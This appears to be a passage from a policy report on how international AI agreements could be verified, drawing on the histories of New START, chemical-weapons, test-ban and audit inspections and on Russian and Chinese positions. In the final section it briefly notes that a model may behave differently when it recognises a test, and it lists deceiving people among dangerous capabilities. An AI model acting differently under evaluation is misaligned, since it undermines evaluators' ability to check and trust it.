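In its last declaration, from September 2022, Russia reported 540 deployed missiles and bombers, well below the limit of 700, and 1,549 warheads, one below the limit. Satellites can check the number of missiles and bombers, but the Americans lost the inspections they needed to check the warhead count, which was much closer to its limit. In its 2025 report, the U.S. State Department was highly confident that Russia had not exceeded the limits on a large scale during 2024, but thought it might have gone slightly over the warhead limit for parts of the year. It conceded that inspections and data would not have removed all the uncertainty.

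After almost five years without inspections, the United States could still rule out a large violation, partly because missiles and submarines take years to build and an old count stays useful. A count of AI chips would go out of date much faster.

### Russia's reasons and the American replies

Russia's objections in August 2022 were practical. In *Foreign Ministry statement on the Treaty on Measures for the Further Reduction* (2022), the Russian Foreign Ministry complained that Western countries had closed their airspace to Russian aircraft and transit countries had tightened their visa rules, while American inspectors faced no such obstacles. It also mentioned Covid cases in the United States. The ministry called the exemption from inspections temporary and promised to lift it as soon as the two sides had solved these problems.

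According to *Understanding the Dispute Over New START* (Bugos, 2023), the United States replied that Russian inspectors had visas, that their aircraft had usable routes and that they could also take commercial flights. The U.S. State Department added that it had been ready to receive them since June 2022 and that Russia had not announced a visit since February 2020. Russia could have tested this by announcing a visit. If a country along the route had then turned the aircraft back, Russia's complaint would have been much stronger. Because Russia never tried, the travel problems look mostly like a pretext, although the airspace closures were real and Russia said it had asked the countries concerned about them and received no answer.

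Russia also had a much older complaint. To stay within the limits, the United States had converted 56 submarine missile launchers and 41 B-52H bombers so that they could no longer deliver nuclear weapons, and Russia said it couldn't reliably confirm the conversions. The Americans answered that they had exhibited the converted weapons and that Russia could examine them as the treaty allowed. This was a genuine dispute about verification, and Russia was asking to see more, the opposite of what a state worried about its secrets would want. Its worry also had some basis. In July 2026 Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy in Geneva, said Washington had confirmed it was ready to re-equip some of its aircraft for nuclear weapons, according to *Гатилов* (Mamrov, 2026). But Russia had kept exchanging inspections for years despite this complaint, so the complaint can't explain why they ended.

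The most serious objection concerned Russia's safety. In December 2022, drones struck Engels, a base for Russian nuclear bombers. In *Foreign Ministry statement regarding the Treaty on Measures for the Further Reduction* (2023), the Russian Foreign Ministry accused Ukraine of targeting treaty sites with American technical and intelligence help, and called the requests for access cynical. Meduza (2023) reported that Putin said it was nonsense to let American inspectors in under these conditions.

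This fear resembles Saddam Hussein's and fits Coe and Vaynman's model well. The war meant that anything Americans noticed at a Russian base could be more useful militarily, so inspections that had been safe in 2019 might no longer be. It is unclear how much more dangerous they had become, since satellites could already see where the bombers were parked. Russia had also closed its sites four months before the strikes on Engels, which counts against this explanation. And fear for its bases can't explain why it cancelled the commission meeting, which was to take place in Egypt.

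The remaining explanation is the state of relations as a whole. Michigan Public (2023) quotes Putin's complaint that NATO openly sought Russia's "strategic defeat" and then expected to visit Russian bases "as if nothing happened". The Russian Foreign Ministry said it could reverse the suspension if Washington made honest efforts towards "general de-escalation". According to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*, Putin's terms were that the United States end its support for Ukraine and bring France and Britain into arms control talks. Six months earlier, Russia's conditions had concerned flight routes.

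Two analysts quoted by Bugos reached much the same conclusion. Andrey Baklitskiy called the suspension "a political decision", made because relations were bad. Heather Williams thought Russia had probably tried to use the treaty as leverage to end American support for Ukraine. This explanation best fits the evidence, including the cancelled meeting. Russia could also give up inspections more easily because the United States publishes a good deal about its nuclear forces anyway. In May 2023, two months after withholding its data from Moscow, Washington published the totals.

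### Limits without inspectors

On 22 September 2025, Putin offered to keep to New START's central limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same and took no steps to upset the nuclear balance. *Russia Proposes One-Year New START Extension* (Liang, 2025) reports that he mentioned American plans for missile interceptors in space as one such step. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes that the offer did not include verification.

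President Trump called Putin's offer to keep to New START's limits after the treaty expired a good idea, but his government never formally answered it. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Trump said he wanted a better one, and his officials wanted it to cover all of Russia's nuclear weapons and address China's growing arsenal. On 11 February Sergei Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, said that Russia would stay within the limits only as long as the United States did (Liang, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, 2026). According to a commentary for the Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank, this moratorium was likely to end immediately if the Americans deployed more weapons, but to last through its first year if the two sides were at least talking.

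Russia and the United States have hardly talked. In August, after six months without a treaty, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Washington had declined a dialogue. In late September, the Kremlin spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that negotiations should have started "yesterday" because they would be long and technical, according to *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (DeCamp, 2026).

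On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen and promised talks on reducing nuclear risks. Their joint statement set out no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Putin said the statement would not force countries to comply, as reported in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

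Russia now appears willing to accept numerical limits on nuclear weapons that each side observes voluntarily. It will also give notice of missile launches, which lowers the risk that someone mistakes a test for an attack. Publicly, Russia says the return of inspectors depends on a political settlement with the United States. Some of its terms may be bargaining positions that it might soften in response to a serious American offer.

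### Other inspections that stopped, and some that didn't

New START was the last of several agreements to collapse. The United States left the INF Treaty in August 2019, after accusing Russia of deploying a banned cruise missile. Inspections under that treaty had ended on schedule in 2001, so neither side had the right to inspect the other's missiles. Russia displayed the missile's canister in January 2019, but American officials stayed away, arguing that they couldn't determine the missile's range from a static display.

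Under the Open Skies Treaty, members flew unarmed aircraft over each other's territory, using cameras that all members could examine beforehand. The United States left in November 2020, citing Russian restrictions on flights over Kaliningrad and near Georgia. Russia then asked the remaining members to guarantee that they would not pass their photographs to Washington, and left in December 2021 after failing to get the guarantees it wanted. Russia had already stopped accepting inspections under the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe in 2007, in a dispute over NATO's enlargement and Russian troops in Georgia and Moldova. It formally withdrew from that treaty in November 2023, and the NATO members suspended it in response.

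Iran is a harsher case. The 2015 nuclear deal gave IAEA inspectors unusually wide access, and they repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its limits. The United States left the deal anyway in 2018, and from 2021 Iran reduced the inspectors' access. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States later joined in bombing the enrichment sites. Iranian officials accused the agency of preparing the way for the attacks, and parliament passed a law suspending cooperation with it. Inspectors later returned to some undamaged sites, but at the end of 2025 they still could not visit the bombed ones or account for Iran's most highly enriched uranium. Another government might reasonably conclude that a bad inspection report may lead to an attack, and that even a record of compliance won't protect it.

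Many other inspections continue. The IAEA still carries out about 3,000 inspections and similar visits a year. International inspectors check civilian chemical plants in dozens of countries, and in July 2023 they confirmed that the United States had destroyed the last of its declared chemical weapons. Russia has stayed in some of these systems. It withdrew its ratification of the nuclear test ban in November 2023 but said it would keep running the monitoring stations it hosts.

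Russia also let international inspectors into a war zone. On 1 September 2022, three and a half weeks after Russia closed its bases to American inspectors, an IAEA team arrived at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine, which Russian troops had occupied since March. Some of its members stayed as a permanent mission. Russia wanted them there because it accused Ukraine of shelling the plant and hoped for witnesses. Unlike the New START inspectors, they worked for an international agency, and the plant held none of Russia's military secrets.

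The inspections that survived are mostly multilateral and of civilian sites. A state that expels an international agency offends many governments, whereas Russia was refusing inspectors only from the United States, with which it was already in open conflict. Multilateral inspections are therefore probably harder to use as leverage in a dispute between two states, though they can still break down, as they did in Iran.

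Remote checks on AI agreements would need no flights or visas, but a host could still stop cooperating with them. New START's data exchanges and notifications were already remote, and Russia stopped those as well. A host could just as easily block the signed logs from its AI chips or stop producing zero-knowledge proofs. A better technique may remove a host's sincere worries about secrecy, but it can't make the host want the agreement. The parties can plan for a breakdown, for example by updating their counts often enough that the last one is still useful when cooperation stops.

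### Russia and rules for AI

Russia has been one of the firmest opponents of international rules on military AI. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further talks on autonomous weapons, with only Belarus, North Korea and Russia against. A broader resolution on military AI passed by 159 votes to 2, with only Russia and North Korea against. In the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, Russian diplomats have argued that existing humanitarian law is sufficient and that each state should decide for itself how humans control its weapons. A government with this view is unlikely to let foreigners check how it controls its own.

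Russia's main complaint about civilian AI is over who makes the rules. Britain did not invite it to the first AI safety summit in 2023, and that November Putin called a Western monopoly in AI unacceptable and dangerous. In July 2025 Russia and the other members of BRICS, a group that includes China, India and Brazil, issued a statement that called for the UN to be at the centre of AI governance. Russia would presumably prefer a UN inspectorate, over which it could have some influence, to a system designed by the United States. But supporting a UN role does not commit Russia to accepting inspections, and the BRICS statement also stressed national sovereignty.

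American hardware would be especially hard for Russia to accept. In 2022 Putin banned state bodies from using foreign software in their critical infrastructure from 2025. In June 2023 the FSB, Russia's security service, said it had found thousands of infected iPhones and accused Apple of working with American intelligence. Apple denied this. Later that year the Russian security company Kaspersky, whose own staff were among the targets, reported that the attackers had used an undocumented feature of Apple's chips. The report gave Russian officials an example of a hidden function in an American chip being used against Russians, though it did not prove that Apple had cooperated.

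Inspections could also reveal how Russia gets its AI chips, as well as how many it has. Since 2022 US sanctions have barred Nvidia from selling its leading AI chips to Russia, so most that have arrived since then came through smugglers and intermediaries. An inspector who reads a chip's serial number could help the manufacturer trace who bought it and passed it on. Russia would therefore probably want immunity for its suppliers, or an end to the sanctions, before declaring anything.

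The other governments may not need Russia's agreement at first, because Russia has so little computing power. Its fastest publicly ranked supercomputer, Chervonenkis, owned by the technology company Yandex, had about 1,600 Nvidia A100 chips when it entered the rankings in 2021. Each chip can perform around 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At 40 per cent of that speed, the whole machine would need about 16 years to reach the earlier example cap of 10²⁶ operations. Russia has other machines, and probably some it doesn't disclose, but it would need many times Chervonenkis's capacity to train a model above the cap within a few months.

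An agreement between the United States and China could begin without Russia, much as the 1963 test ban began without France and China. Russian consent would matter more if the limits covered military uses of AI, which may need only smaller models, or if the agreement relied on the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto. It would also matter if a foreign company moved its chips to Siberia, where electricity is cheap and the climate is cold, to escape a cap at home.

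Washington and Beijing could reduce that last risk by controlling what they sell. Russia can't make advanced AI chips, so it must get nearly all of them from foreign suppliers, directly or through intermediaries. If the two governments agreed to sell large numbers only to buyers who accept checks, Russia would have to accept the checks or do without the chips. American export controls already withhold the chips, so the agreement would have to add an offer to supply them. China would also have to agree, and it has so far shown little interest in helping Washington restrict Russia's access to technology.

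## When has China let foreign inspectors in, and when has it refused?

China has never let American inspectors near its nuclear weapons, and for decades it has declined to join the limits that Washington and Moscow negotiated. Yet it has received more chemical weapons inspections than any other country, and in 2022 it opened audit files to an American regulator after years of treating them as possible state secrets. China may refuse inspections on principle and make exceptions only when it has to give up little. Or it may bargain over them, considering who else must accept them, how much the inspectors will see and what it gets in return. The difference matters for an AI agreement because other governments can make an offer to a state that bargains.

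### Chemical plants and civilian reactors

China signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993 and ratified it in 1997. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit both military sites and civilian plants that handle chemicals with military uses. By the end of 2024 they had made 701 visits to China, about 25 a year, including 508 to civilian plants, according to *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a white paper from the Chinese government's State Council Information Office.

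China receives the most inspections because it has the most declared plants, and the same rules apply to every member. Staying outside the treaty would have hurt its chemical industry, because members may not trade certain chemicals with non-members. China also wanted the treaty to deal with the large numbers of chemical weapons that Japanese troops left there after the Second World War. Japan must now pay to destroy them. In its white paper, China complains that Japan has missed four deadlines and urges the OPCW to step up its verification of the work.

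Routine inspectors check what a plant has declared, under managed access. Any member may demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site, but none did in the treaty's first 25 years. China has therefore undergone frequent inspections for almost three decades without facing the most intrusive kind.

The IAEA has much narrower access. Its safeguards check that civilian nuclear material stays in civilian use. As a recognised nuclear power, China had no duty to accept them, but all five such powers eventually offered some civilian sites for inspection. China was the last to do so, in 1988. It draws up the list of eligible sites and can remove sites from it, and the agency inspects only a few of them, including an enrichment plant with Russian centrifuges.

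Sha Zukang, who was China's chief negotiator on the nuclear test ban, said in the Wilson Center's *Oral History Interview with Sha Zukang* (2016) that China at first saw the IAEA as a "watchdog" for the developed countries but came to value its help in bringing a new nuclear industry up to technical standards. Both arrangements continue. The IAEA case is the weaker evidence of openness, because China chose the sites itself.

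### The search of the *Yinhe*

In late July 1993 American intelligence officers concluded that the *Yinhe*, a Chinese container ship bound for Iran, was carrying thiodiglycol and thionyl chloride, ingredients of mustard gas and nerve gas. John Tkacik, then a China analyst at the State Department, told the story in an oral history excerpted in *Spy vs. Spy* (van Heijst, 2018). He recalled that Washington did not accuse Beijing until the ship had left Chinese ports, for fear that someone would remove the evidence. The Chinese government replied that it had checked and there were no such chemicals on board. It refused a search, saying that the ship was sovereign and that China had given its word.

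American warships and aircraft followed the *Yinhe* for nearly a month. By late August, the two governments and Saudi Arabia were close to a compromise, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Saudis May Inspect Chinese Cargo Due in Iran* (1993). The ship would dock at the Saudi port of Dammam, and Saudi officials would direct the search. Chinese officials took part, and American experts attended. The search began with the container the Americans suspected, which held toys and ballpoint pens. After all 600 containers had been searched, the State Department admitted there was no evidence of the chemicals, the Los Angeles Times reported in *No Chemicals on Chinese Vessel, State Dept. Says*.

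China demanded a public apology and $13 million in damages. The State Department called the affair "unfortunate" but did not formally apologise, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China Asks U.S. Apology, Damages for Search of Ship*. The United States had also imposed trade sanctions over a separate claim that China had sold missile parts to Pakistan, and Chinese officials used the episode to discredit that claim. Tkacik said Chinese officials kept citing the *Yinhe* afterwards whenever Washington raised intelligence about Chinese exports. The grievance was justified, but it was also convenient for China, whose record on such exports Tkacik thought was still poor.

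The accusation had been public and damaging, but the search cleared China. Judging by its next major negotiation, Beijing cared more about who could order an inspection, and on what evidence, than about how inspections can protect the innocent, especially when a third country runs them.

### Thirty votes for an inspection

Tkacik recalls that Sha Zukang was the Chinese diplomat who took the first American enquiry related to the *Yinhe*. Sha later led China's delegation at the talks on a complete nuclear test ban in Geneva from 1994 to 1996. *Unfinished Business*, a history of the talks from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), describes two disputes in which Sha pressed China's position especially hard.

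One dispute was over what evidence could justify an inspection. The United States wanted to be able to request one based on any information, including its own intelligence. China wanted to allow only data from the treaty's own network of monitoring stations. Sha said that China had been a victim of false American intelligence, and accused Washington of appointing itself the world's police. China mostly lost this argument. The final text lets states use evidence from national technical means if they respect international law, a condition the negotiators understood to exclude espionage.

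The other dispute was over the votes needed for an inspection. Under the chemical weapons treaty, which China had signed six months before the *Yinhe* affair, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. For the test ban, China insisted that the council approve each inspection before it could start, and it wanted a two-thirds majority. The draft required only a simple majority. Sha called the issue "make or break" and said China would not sign the text as it stood. After bilateral talks, the United States accepted a threshold of 30 votes out of 51.

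A simple majority would be 26 votes and two thirds would be 34, so they settled on 30, halfway between. This gave China some protection against an inspection ordered by the United States and its allies. North America and Western Europe have 10 seats, Eastern Europe has 7, and East Asia and the Pacific have 8, one of which China could expect to fill. If every member from these regions except China supported an American request, which is unlikely given that they include Russia, the United States would have 24 votes. It would need two more from Africa, Latin America, the Middle East and South Asia to reach a simple majority, but six more to reach 30.

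The *Yinhe* incident probably hardened China's position, but it can't be the only reason for it. Russia and Israel also wanted a two-thirds majority, and a nuclear test site is more sensitive than a chemical plant.

China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996, although its weapons scientists and military officers had deep reservations. Gill and Medeiros's *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies* attributes the decision largely to outside pressure. After January 1996 China was the only country still testing, Japan had frozen grants to it in protest, and nearly all developing countries wanted the ban. Sha Zukang, China's negotiator for the treaty, gave a similar account of its decision in 1995 to support extending the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely. He won over his colleagues partly by pointing out that many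 developing countries had already sponsored the proposal.

Nobody can demand an inspection under the test ban because it is not in force, and neither China nor the United States has ratified it. China has also been slow to complete its part of the monitoring network. According to the white paper, its first stations were certified in December 2016, twenty years after it signed the treaty, and six had been certified by August 2025. Global Times (2025) reported that work on certifying two more began that October.

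These delays have made a recent dispute harder to settle. In February 2026, according to Newsday, American officials accused China of a secret nuclear test in 2020. China denies it, and Shen Jian, its disarmament ambassador, said Washington was looking for an excuse to resume its own tests. An inspection soon after the alleged explosion might have established whether a test took place.

### Auditors under threat of delisting

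The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the auditors of companies listed in the United States, including foreign companies. For more than a decade, China denied the board full access to auditors in mainland China and Hong Kong, arguing that audit papers might contain state secrets. In 2020 Congress passed a law to bar companies from American exchanges if the board could not inspect their auditors for three years in a row. This put more than 200 Chinese companies at risk of delisting.

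On 26 August 2022 the two sides signed an agreement. The PCAOB's *Fact Sheet* (2022) describes three provisions that would give the board complete access if China kept to them. The board alone would choose which firms and audits to examine, its inspectors would see the audit papers in full, and they could interview anyone involved. The board's chair, Erica Williams, called the agreement a first step that her staff now had to test (PCAOB, 2022). More than 30 staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong examining the work of two firms, and in December the board concluded that it had received complete access. In a statement carried by the legal publisher CCH, the US Securities and Exchange Commission called this the first time China had allowed inspections that met American standards.

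China won some limits. The inspectors worked in Hong Kong instead of on the mainland. Chinese regulators said they would pass on the documents themselves and take part in the interviews. Inspectors could look at some items, such as personal data, but not keep a copy. China also limited the inspections on its own. Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including the oil producers PetroChina and Sinopec, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange, which, whatever their stated reasons, reduced what American inspectors could see in future years.

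The agreement lasted beyond its first deadline, partly because the threat of a trading ban remained. In December 2022 Congress shortened the period before a ban from three years to two. In November 2023 the board fined three Chinese audit firms a total of $7.9 million.

### Nuclear limits and the second COVID study

In its white paper on arms control, the Chinese government sets out when it would accept nuclear limits. The states with the largest arsenals must first make "drastic and substantive" cuts that are verifiable, irreversible and legally binding. The other nuclear powers should join "when conditions are ripe". Until then, the Chinese government argues, each state should decide for itself how much to disclose, and openness about intentions matters more than openness about numbers. Rust (2025), in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, writes that the document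 may disappoint readers hoping for detail on China's arsenal, but that such detail was never likely.

China has a military reason for this reticence. It promises not to use nuclear weapons first, so its much smaller arsenal has to survive an attack, and hiding the number and location of its weapons helps them survive. Gill and Medeiros found that the Chinese military had long treated concealment as a form of deterrence. The United States and Russia each have more than 5,000 warheads and China has more than 600, according to the Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). An inspector who located 50 warheads would therefore expose a much larger share of China's arsenal than of the American one.

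But China's conditions have changed. Gill and Medeiros report that in the early 1980s it said it would consider joining talks once the superpowers had halved their arsenals. By 1988 it was asking for "drastic" cuts, without giving a number. The superpowers have since cut their arsenals by far more than half. In July 2020 Fu Cong, the foreign ministry's arms control chief, said that China would gladly join the talks if the United States came down to China's level, but added that he knew this would not happen, which makes his condition hard to tell from a refusal.

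China briefly discussed nuclear arms control with the United States in November 2023, but in July 2024 it suspended plans for another round in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. It had used the same tactic before. Gill and Medeiros note that after NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, China cut back even port visits and officer exchanges.

In February 2026 China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, told the Conference on Disarmament that three-way nuclear arms control talks would be unfair, unreasonable and unworkable (*中国裁军事务大使沈健在2026年裁军谈判会议高级别周全会的发言*). Nine months later, at the Shenzhen summit, China agreed to hold talks on nuclear risk. Trump called this a first but gave no date for the talks, according to IANS's *Trump says China agreed to nuclear-risk talks* (2026). Talks about risk need not involve limits or inspectors, so China may have changed its position less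 than Trump implied.

The dispute over the origins of COVID-19 led to a similar request for access, though it did not concern arms control. In January 2021, after months of negotiating the terms, China admitted a team of experts convened by the World Health Organization (WHO) to Wuhan, where the first known outbreak occurred. Chinese scientists made up half of the joint team and had done most of the underlying research, and the visitors did not get all the raw data they requested on early patients. The joint team judged a laboratory accident extremely unlikely.

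In July 2021 the WHO proposed a second study that would include audits of laboratories in the area. Zeng Yixin, a deputy health minister, rejected the plan within a week, calling it arrogant towards science. China argued that investigators should now look in other countries. China was criticised for refusing but faced no penalty comparable to the delisting threat. In 2025 a WHO advisory group reported that China had still not supplied much of the information the group wanted.

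### Secrecy and data laws

Several laws would restrict an inspector at a Chinese data centre. The State Secrets Law allows officials to classify information about science, technology and the economy as well as defence. A data centre with military or government customers would probably hold some such information. A 2024 revision also requires government bodies to protect "work secrets", which are unclassified but could do harm if leaked.

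Under the Data Security Law of 2021, nobody may give data stored in China to a foreign court or law enforcement agency without official approval. The Personal Information Protection Law has a similar rule for personal data. It is unclear whether treaty inspectors would count as a law enforcement agency, and few companies would want to risk breaking the law. Companies must also pass a security assessment before they send "important data" abroad, and the activity logs of AI chips might qualify. Each remote attestation a chip sent abroad would therefore raise a legal problem. A zero-knowledge proof would raise a smaller one, since it reveals only that the claim is true.

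Staff would also worry about what they could tell inspectors, because since 2023 the Counter-Espionage Law has covered unclassified documents and data that bear on national security. An engineer would want written permission before telling an inspector where the chips came from. Even recording a site's exact coordinates could require approval, because China restricts surveying by foreigners.

None of these laws would stop a government that had decided to allow inspections. They mainly prevent companies from cooperating on their own. Nearly all of them let officials approve a disclosure, and the Data Security Law requires officials to consider China's treaties when they handle foreign requests. In the audit dispute, for example, rules from 2009 required Chinese regulators to lead any on-site inspection of audits for overseas listings. As the delisting deadline approached, the securities regulator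 proposed dropping that requirement, and it later did so.

### Principle or price?

If China bargains over foreign inspection, its answer should depend on whether other states face the same rules, whether inspectors would reach military sites and what it would lose by refusing. An objection in principle should have led it to refuse even when it had a lot to lose.

| Request | Same rules for others? | Military sites in scope? | Cost of refusing | China's answer |
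|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons inspections | Yes | Yes, but most visits are to civilian plants | Trade restrictions, no treaty claim on Japan | Yes |
| IAEA safeguards | Similar offers by the other four nuclear powers | No | Small | Yes, at sites it lists |
| Search of the *Yinhe* | No | No | A ship stranded under naval watch | Yes, after a month |
| Test-ban inspections | Yes | Yes | Isolation as the last country testing | Yes, with 30 votes, but not ratified |
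| Audit inspections | Yes, for auditors of US-listed companies | No | Delisting of more than 200 companies | Yes |
| US-Russian nuclear limits | Not yet agreed | Yes | Small | No |
| Second COVID-19 study | No | Not explicitly | Criticism | No |

China's decisions best fit the penalty it faced for refusing. It accepted inspection in all five cases where refusing carried a heavy penalty or inspection was a small burden. It refused in the two cases where the penalty was small and inspectors might have found something damaging. Equal treatment matters less than Chinese officials suggest, since China gave way on the search of the *Yinhe*, the least equal of the seven requests. The pattern is only suggestive, because there are just seven cases and nobody can measure the penalties and burdens precisely.

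A 1997 agreement also suggests that China does not rule out inspections of military sites on principle. China, Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan limited their forces near their shared borders and agreed to inspections of those forces. China accepted inspectors from neighbours with whom relations were improving, and it could inspect their forces in return. It has not let any country inspect its nuclear forces, and outsiders cannot tell whether it refuses on principle or would agree in exchange for concessions that nobody will offer.

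China's support for verification in other fields is harder to judge. In the white paper, China calls for a biological weapons protocol with effective verification and a verifiable ban on producing nuclear material for weapons. But the United States abandoned talks on such a protocol in 2001, and negotiations on the ban have been stuck for decades, so neither position has yet required China to admit inspectors. China also asserts in the white paper that each state has the right to control the data and computing infrastructure on its territory.

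China would be most likely to accept inspections of its data centres if they resembled those of the chemical weapons regime, with an international body making routine visits to civilian sites under rules that also applied in the United States. China would probably resist letting American intelligence alone trigger a visit, and would want a say in who votes on one. It would also need a reason to agree, since no treaty yet attaches serious consequences to refusal. It might first move its military and other sensitive computing to sites outside the agreement. Inspectors would then need a way to check that the excluded sites were as small as China claimed.

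## What have Chinese officials and scholars said about verifying AI agreements?

Since 2023, the Chinese government has said much about who should write the rules for AI but very little about how states would check that others follow them. The word "verification" does not appear in the English texts of its main statements on AI. Several Chinese scholars have called for jointly designed checks, cryptographic evidence or both. But they don't speak for the government, and it is unclear how much their support reveals about what Beijing would accept.

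### What the government has published

China's government set out its principles in October 2023 in the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023). It released a thirteen-point plan at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Global AI Governance Action Plan*, 2025). Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at the same conference, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement a year later (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). Xi spoke in Shanghai the day after the signing (Xi, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, 2026). That autumn, the state news agency published China's accounts of his two meetings with Trump.

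| Text | Sovereignty | Equal treatment | Nearest thing to verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initiative, 2023 | Suppliers of AI should respect other countries' sovereignty and laws | Equal rights to develop AI, and equal rules for all countries | Testing according to risk; AI that people can review, monitor and trace |
| Action plan, 2025 | A guiding principle of the whole plan | A fair and inclusive system, with the UN as the main channel | Risk testing, traceable AI services, mutual recognition of safety assessments |
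| Cooperation organisation, 2026 | Respect for sovereignty | Any state may join | Nothing among its three priorities |
| Xi's speech, July 2026 | Not mentioned | No country's security above that of others | Technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response |
| Summit accounts, September and November 2026 | Not mentioned in connection with AI | "Respect, fairness, and reciprocity" in relations generally | A channel for communicating about incidents |

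The sovereignty principle in the 2023 initiative is mostly about trade, and holds that a country supplying AI abroad should obey the buyer's laws. A chip that sent its activity log to Washington would presumably break this principle unless China had agreed to it. China therefore has grounds to refuse checks that another state imposes, but not those in a treaty it has signed. It accepted chemical weapons inspectors under such a treaty.

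Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's coordinator for AI affairs, was more specific about equality in a speech in August. According to *Remarks by Sun Xiaobo* (2026), China wants all countries to have an equal part in decisions and equal benefits, with the UN as the main channel. In an inspection system, that would mean a say in the rules, which China fought for in the test-ban talks. That position fits less well with a deal between Washington and Beijing alone, though China has agreed to bilateral talks on AI.

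The official statements closest to verification do not require foreign inspection. Under mutual recognition, one country accepts the results of another's safety tests without repeating them, so it relies on the other country's testers. The action plan lists mutual recognition among ways to help developing countries, next to joint laboratories and training programmes. The initiative does not say who should be able to review, monitor and trace AI, and Xi did not say who would do the monitoring he called for. A Chinese regulator could do all of this work without any foreigner seeing the results.

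The Chinese government asked for verification in other fields in its white paper on arms control, but it hasn't done so for AI. It hasn't proposed a cap on computing or on models in its AI texts either, so it has little reason to propose a way of checking compliance with one.

The new organisation is unlikely to become an inspectorate. Its council may set up subsidiary bodies, which could in principle include one for inspections, but its priorities are training and technology for developing countries, matching suppliers with buyers, and supporting the UN, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. Its 37 members include Russia and Brazil but not the United States, which would be very unlikely to let a body based in Shanghai check American data centres.

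Chinese officials often repeat that AI must remain under human control. In *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a DigiChina forum of specialists, Rebecca Arcesati notes that "control" in Chinese policy can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. She adds that Xi's speech contained his first known reference to the risk of losing control of AI specifically. That may be a real change in his thinking, but two governments could promise human control and mean different things by it. Inspectors would need a more exact commitment that they could check, such as a cap of 10²⁶ operations.

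China and the United States can describe even a short understanding differently. The Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI and does not mention the agreement on military decisions that Bessent described. The account of the September summit, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), has a little more on AI, but the only commitments it lists are to talk and to set up the incident channel.

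Officials are much more pointed about American export controls. In the 2023 initiative, China opposes "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply of AI technology. After calling for human control in his Shanghai speech, Xi urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. Both passages plainly refer to American restrictions on chips, though neither names the United States. Those restrictions were still in dispute at the Shenzhen meeting, as Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

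### What scholars have proposed

Dong Ting, an associate professor at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, makes the clearest Chinese argument for verification. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026), she argues that rivals can cooperate without first building trust, contrary to the common view. She points out that the Cold War superpowers used seismic monitoring, satellites and inspections so that neither had to rely on the other's good intentions.

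Dong proposes that third parties test a model's most dangerous capabilities, such as writing code for cyberattacks or deceiving people, before release. Others could repeat the tests. After release, the system would record which model ran, which tools it used and what it did, in a form that reveals tampering. Others would hold these records as well as the developer. Cryptography could prove to an outsider that something had happened without revealing the model or its data.

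When the American company Anthropic unveiled its Mythos model in April 2026, it gave access first to selected institutions. Dong complains that the risks of such models are judged mostly by standards that American institutions wrote for American products, and that access follows geopolitical camps more closely than safety records. She argues that terms such as "frontier threshold" then give export controls "a respectable name". But she concedes that an open safety pledge, however sincere, offers Washington little reassurance without outside checks.

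Suppose China and the United States agreed to withhold any model that scored above 60 on a test of hacking ability. A cryptographic proof could show that a Chinese model had scored 55 without revealing anything else about it, but not that the test was fair or that 60 was the right limit. If American companies had written the test, China might reject the result even if the proof was sound. Dong therefore wants the checks to be jointly designed. She also wants them to be continuous, because companies update models quickly and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

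Dong focuses mainly on what models can do rather than on how much computing went into training them. She does not say whether foreign inspectors should enter Chinese data centres or whether chips should report how they are used. Her article is good evidence that cryptographic proofs appeal to at least one Chinese specialist, but it offers little evidence about Chinese views on inspections or chip reporting.

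Xiao Qian, deputy director of the same centre, makes more modest proposals in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). Xiao recommends that the two governments compare their methods of testing models, set up a technical working group and name emergency contacts. The article also suggests that they avoid new sanctions just before a meeting. Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls a similar approach "AI safety in parallel", in which each country shares information about threats and good practice but looks after its own models. None of this requires verification, because neither side would have promised to limit anything.

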